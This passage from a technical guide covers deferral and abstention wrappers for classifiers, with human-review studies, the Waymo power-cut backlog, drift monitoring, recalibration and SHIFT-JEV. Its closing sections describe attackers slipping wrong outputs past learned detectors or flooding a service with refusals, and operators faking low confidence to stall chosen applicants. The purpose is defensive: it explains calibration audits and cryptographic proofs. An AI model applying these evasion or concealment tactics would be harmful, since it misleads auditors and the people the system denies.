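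Clinicians may have read a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though everyone in that group first had to confirm that a deferral did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among the 78 who had. This suggests training could help, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could also explain part of the change.

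A deferral message can also improve decisions. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 pictures on which the model had deferred, 20 with each of four messages. The researchers chose the pictures so that the model was right on half of them. The table gives the participants' accuracy, and its right-hand column is calculated from the paper's averages.

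| | Model's prediction hidden | Model's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling participants that the model had deferred may have made them look harder. Showing them the prediction did more harm than good. When the prediction was the only message, a right one raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Without seeing the prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is no better than guessing. A clinic that tests its reviewer on ordinary pictures will therefore probably underestimate how many of the tool's errors the reviewer misses.

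The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Participants in the Serengeti study always worked with a model and made one decision per picture. The clinicians had no model in the baseline condition, and after a deferral they saw scores for some diseases but not for others. The clinic's tool looks for one disease, so its reviewers are closer to the Serengeti participants, although Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact findings will carry over to other tasks. On this evidence, the clinic should tell the reviewer that the wrapper deferred and hide the tool's answer until the reviewer has recorded a reading. If the tool later covers several diseases, the form should require the reviewer to enter an answer for each disease whose score is withheld, though neither study tested that.

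The thresholds depend on the result. If the reviewer's miss rate rose from 25% to 32%, the loss from degrading when the tool is wrong would increase from 6 to 7.4. The upper threshold would fall only slightly, from 0.933 to 0.926, but the lower one would rise from 0.40 to 0.53.

### When the cases arrive together

Suppose the wrapper normally sends 150 of the clinic's 1,000 daily pictures to review, somewhat fewer than in the test, and the reviewers can read 200 a day. If each picture independently had a 15% chance of going to review, the load would stay between about 128 and 172 on 95% of days. A manager could reasonably conclude that a capacity of 200 is enough.

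Deferred cases often share a cause, though. One morning, the camera's maker installs an update that changes the colours slightly. The file header still names the right camera, so the pictures pass the written rule, but the learned domain check puts hundreds of them in the borderline band. The load rises to 550 pictures, and 350 are still waiting at the end of the day. If the clinic reverses the update overnight, the backlog still takes seven days to clear, because the reviewers can read only 50 extra pictures a day. If nobody reverses it for three days, 1,050 pictures are waiting and clearing them takes 21 days.

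Lowering the upper threshold would shorten the queue, but the wrapper would then act on more pictures when the tool's error rate is least certain. Until someone has checked the new colours, the wrapper should refuse any pictures beyond the reviewers' capacity, so that patients don't wait a week to learn they have to go elsewhere.

When the reviewers are short-staffed but the pictures are normal, the scores are still valid, so the clinic can review the pictures that benefit most from review. Compared with the next best action, a review saves 2 at a score of 0.80 but only 0.5 at 0.90 or 0.50. The reviewers should therefore start with pictures near 0.80 and work outwards.

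### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's self-driving taxis had a surge like this on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a "concentrated spike" in these requests, which created a backlog and delayed replies. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the driving software could often handle them.

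According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's public utilities regulator, lights began to fail at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Waymo says that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

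The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three cars obstructed the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. SFCTA also refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figures suggest this is the number of stops, not cars.

Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and not an apparent failure of the cars' software. Each request may have been reasonable on its own, and a test that sent requests one at a time would have passed. The fallback failed because too many cars needed it at once and because a car waiting in a junction obstructs traffic. Before Waymo had explained the delays, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On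 Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could make the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so the order of the replies mattered.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for help less often. The alert is a clear improvement, since nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. Marking an area this way reduces the queue by letting cars act in cases they used to defer. Whether that is safe depends on how often they would be wrong, and that rate is missing from Waymo's two accounts. At the city's hearing in March, the company declined to disclose how many remote workers it has for each car, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge it could handle now.

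The clinic can prepare more simply by setting an alarm at, say, 100 waiting pictures, naming the person who must find the cause, and having the wrapper switch from review to refusal when the queue reaches a full day's work.

### What to log and watch

The log should record both scores, the state and the reason. It should also record the versions of the model, checks and thresholds, where each picture came from, how long any review took and what the reviewer decided. The clinic can then use these records to track several rates.

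| Rate | Changes it can detect |
|---|---|
| Share of pictures in each state, by reason | A new camera, missing records, a surge |
| Share of pictures that the tool calls diseased | A change in how common the disease is |
| Average of each score | Gradual changes in the pictures |
| How often the reviewer overrules the tool | More errors among doubtful pictures |
| Errors in a random sample of the outputs acted on | More errors among confident outputs |

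The first three rates can be calculated without knowing the right answers, so they are available at once. But they can stay flat while errors rise through concept drift, such as a new guideline on which eyes count as diseased. In the clinic's test, the wrapper acted on 736 of 1,000 pictures, and 21 of those outputs were wrong. If the guideline makes 5% of the 715 right outputs wrong, errors rise to 57 and the selective risk goes from 2.9% to 7.7%. The pictures haven't changed, so the wrapper still acts on 736, degrades 201 and refuses 63.

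*dashi* (2026), which presents a software library for detecting such changes, gives the example of sepsis, where doctors replaced one set of diagnostic criteria with another.

Only the random sample measures errors among the outputs acted on, and it is slow to detect a change. If the clinic checks 2% of these outputs, or about 15 a day, a week's sample will contain about two errors before the guideline changes and six after. Chance could easily produce that difference. Over four working weeks the numbers are about eight and 23, which is convincing, but by then the wrapper has acted on more than 700 extra wrong outputs. Priye and colleagues' monitor also missed most small changes of this kind. A clinic should therefore also keep a list of outside events, such as a new guideline, a camera update or a contract with another hospital, that require a check before the statistics show a change.

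Separating the rates by source also helps. If a new branch sends 5% of the pictures and the tool errs on 30% of that branch's pictures, the overall error rate rises by little more than a percentage point. *dashi* recommends monitoring each source separately, recalibrating locally where one differs, and restricting use where the model doesn't transfer well enough.

### When to recalibrate

A change in how common the disease is can leave the tool's ranking intact and make its probabilities wrong. If pictures of healthy eyes and pictures of diseased eyes each look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Suppose the share of patients with the disease rises from 10% to 20%. The odds of disease were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 4, so the builder multiplies the odds for every picture by 9/4, or 2.25.

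| Tool's answer | Old probability of being right | Corrected probability | Old state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.95 | 0.894 | Act | Degrade |
| Diseased | 0.90 | 0.953 | Degrade | Act |

The two changes partly cancel in the coverage figure, which is another reason not to rely on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that calibration generally degrades faster than accuracy when the data change, and that 50 to 200 labelled examples are enough to estimate the new share. Fifty is too few for the clinic, because with a true share of 20%, a sample of 50 could easily give an estimate anywhere from 9% to 31%. A sample of 200 narrows that range to between about 14% and 26%.

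Not every change in the class mix calls for a correction. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) kept a threshold fixed while moderately changing how common each class was. One model's average selective risk rose from 20.5% to 20.9% on one dataset and from 3.1% to 3.9% on another. A second model's selective risk changed by at most 0.3 points on any dataset, and coverage changed by at most 1.9 points for either model. On the first dataset, the first model's selective risk was 20.5% and the second's was 7.9%, so choosing the better model mattered more than correcting for the shift.

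A builder can decide whether to recalibrate by applying the correction to stored scores and counting how many pictures change state. If only a few do, the clinic can leave the thresholds alone and keep sampling. If many do, or if the sampled error rate is above the limit, the builder should recalibrate and certify the cut-off again on fresh labelled cases. Those cases must include a random sample of the outputs the wrapper acts on. The reviewer's readings need no extra labelling, but they cover only pictures that the wrapper deferred, so a correction fitted to them alone may be wrong for the high scores that matter most.

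### SHIFT-JEV

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) combined monitoring, abstention and retraining into a four-step system for language models that return a probability for each option in a fixed list.

1. **Score each decision.** A logistic regression estimates the risk of an error from the model's probabilities, the number of options and whether the model strays from the required answer format. For the smaller model, it also uses whether the decision changes when the options change order.
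2. **Certify the cut-off.** The researchers use Learn then Test on held-out labelled cases. They also certify a second cut-off on two practice datasets that differ from the training data.
3. **Watch the stream.** Three detectors look for changes in the scores, the inputs and the mix of answers. After an alarm, or for an unfamiliar input, the stricter of the two cut-offs applies.
4. **Test every update.** When labelled data from a new source arrive, the system retrains the model. It keeps the new version only if that version does significantly better on new cases and loses no more than 5 points of accuracy on old ones.

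The most useful detector for a three-state wrapper is also the simplest. It takes the last 50 decisions and compares the number of each answer with the usual number by a chi-squared test. If the clinic's tool normally calls 5 pictures in 50 diseased and now calls 15, the statistic is

(15 − 5)² ÷ 5 + (35 − 45)² ÷ 45 = 22.2

A single test at the usual 5% level would flag anything above 3.8. A detector that tests one window after another needs a higher limit, which Saeed and colleagues set by simulation so that at most 5% of unchanged streams raised an alarm. The detector caught 95% to 99% of changes in class frequency, which detectors based on confidence and on features missed. Those changes did not lower the models' accuracy, so an alarm of this kind is a reason to look at some cases but not, by itself, to stop the service.

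The abstention tests used two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on nine changed datasets. Each model was trained three times, for a total of 27 tests per model. The target was a selective risk of at most 10%.

| Method | Coverage, small model | Tests over the limit | Coverage, larger model | Tests over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, certified cut-off | 43.4% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 5 of 27 |
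| Conformal sets | 53.6% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified cut-off | 37.9% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter cut-off for every input | 32.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 2 of 27 |

Most of the improvement came from the learned score, which did about as well with one cut-off as the full system did with its routing of unfamiliar inputs. Applying the stricter cut-off to every input exceeded the limit least often, but Saeed and colleagues found that rule after seeing the results and say it needs confirming. They had also tried including an input's distance from the training data in the risk score, but this increased the number of tests over the limit. Predictions for inputs far from the training data were often wrong under one kind of shift and often right under another, so a distance weight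 fitted to two practice datasets did not transfer.

With a 5% target, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit because it withheld almost everything, accepting none of the changed inputs with the small model and 1.4% with the larger one. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, so that every answer was wrong, the system still answered about 60% of the questions. On the two hardest datasets, even the small model's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no cut-off could make that model useful there.

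With the update rule, the small model reached 70.5% accuracy across old and new tasks, better than all five standard retraining methods. But the larger model scored 0.4 to 1.4 points below them because the rule rejected some useful updates. A clinic might accept that loss, since the rule also rejects most useless updates and each accepted update requires a new certificate.

### Attackers who want a wrong output accepted

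A fraudster may want a bank's wrapper to act on a forged cheque. Certificates don't protect against this, because an attacker chooses inputs unlike the labelled sample. Learned detectors are also a weak defence. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner got past all ten detectors they examined.

Their own method has a guarantee that holds for any inputs, including ones from an attacker who knows the model. It examines a whole batch of unlabelled inputs before deciding which to answer:

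1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples.
2. Search for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the training examples but often disagrees with it on the new batch.
3. Reject the inputs on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such classifier remains.

The idea extends El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy, which answers only when all the rules that fit the training data give the same answer. Looking at the whole batch matters because a group of inputs can be suspicious even when each one looks ordinary. A bank might find nothing odd about one cheque but should investigate 300 nearly identical ones.

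With high probability, the method keeps the sum of two rates below a small number ε: the share of ordinary inputs that it rejects and the share of the new inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. As in conformal risk control, the errors are a share of all inputs, so the guarantee does not limit selective risk.

There can be no fixed limit on how many of the new inputs the method rejects, because rejecting all of them may be right. However, the rejection rate can exceed the rate for ordinary inputs by at most the difference between the distributions of new and ordinary inputs. If an attacker supplies 30% of a batch and the rest is ordinary, the rejection rate is at most 30 percentage points higher than for ordinary inputs.

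The guarantee also requires that the right answers follow a fixed rule from a known, fairly simple family. With n training examples and a family of complexity d, ε shrinks roughly as √(d/n), compared with d/n in ordinary learning. For d = 10 and n = 100,000, ε is 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a large neural network, d is too big for the bound to have much practical value. If even the best rule in the family is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a total much below about 10%, again ignoring constants.

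Goldwasser and colleagues tested the method on handwritten letters, training on lower case and adding capitals or adversarial examples to the test set. A simple version was accurate on what it accepted and rejected mostly the added letters. A wrapper that must answer immediately can't wait for a batch, but it can run such a check every night and send suspicious groups to a person. It should also limit repeated attempts by one sender. Its refusal messages should give reasons that help an honest sender, such as "The patient is under 18", and leave out exact scores, which mainly help someone probing the threshold.

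### Attackers who want mass refusals

An attacker can also harm a service by making it refuse. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Lorenz and colleagues on attacks that push many inputs into the fallback, so that the service becomes unavailable or its operator has to pay for a lot of human review.

This limits how far stricter thresholds can protect a wrapper, because tightening them against wrong outputs always makes refusals easier to provoke. The plans for an accidental surge, particularly the queue alarm, help here too. The clinic should also limit how much of the review queue one source can fill. If no hospital can use more than 50 of the 200 daily reviews, a flood from one hospital leaves at least 150 for the others. Controlling who can add training examples also helps, because some of these attacks work through the training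 data.

### Operators who use refusals to turn people away

The third threat comes from whoever runs the wrapper. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender marks them as "uncertain" and sends them through a long review until they give up, so regulators see few rejections. The paper proves that an operator can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while keeping its answers correct, so an audit of accuracy would not detect the manipulation.

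An auditor can detect the operator's dishonest scores by checking calibration, which means comparing the scores with how often the model is right. Suppose the lender's model reports a score of 0.60 for each of 200 applicants in one group, and its answers are right for 180 of them. If the scores were honest, about 120 answers would be right, and chance can't explain a difference of 60. The auditor has to check that group separately, because if it makes up 2% of all applicants, its gap of 30 percentage points adds only 0.6 points to the average gap across all applicants.

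The lender could still cheat by showing the auditor scores from a different model. Rabanser and colleagues prevent this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the lender prove claims about the model without revealing its internal workings. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases, and the lender proves that the deployed model produced the scores and that their calibration error is below a public limit.

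The proof works only if the reference cases include enough people from the affected group, so the auditor must already have some idea of who might be affected. Failing the test doesn't establish bad intent, because careless calibration produces the same gap. The proof covers only the scores. A lender whose scores pass the test could still leave some applicants' files at the bottom of the review queue, so an auditor should also ask for waiting times and final decisions by group.
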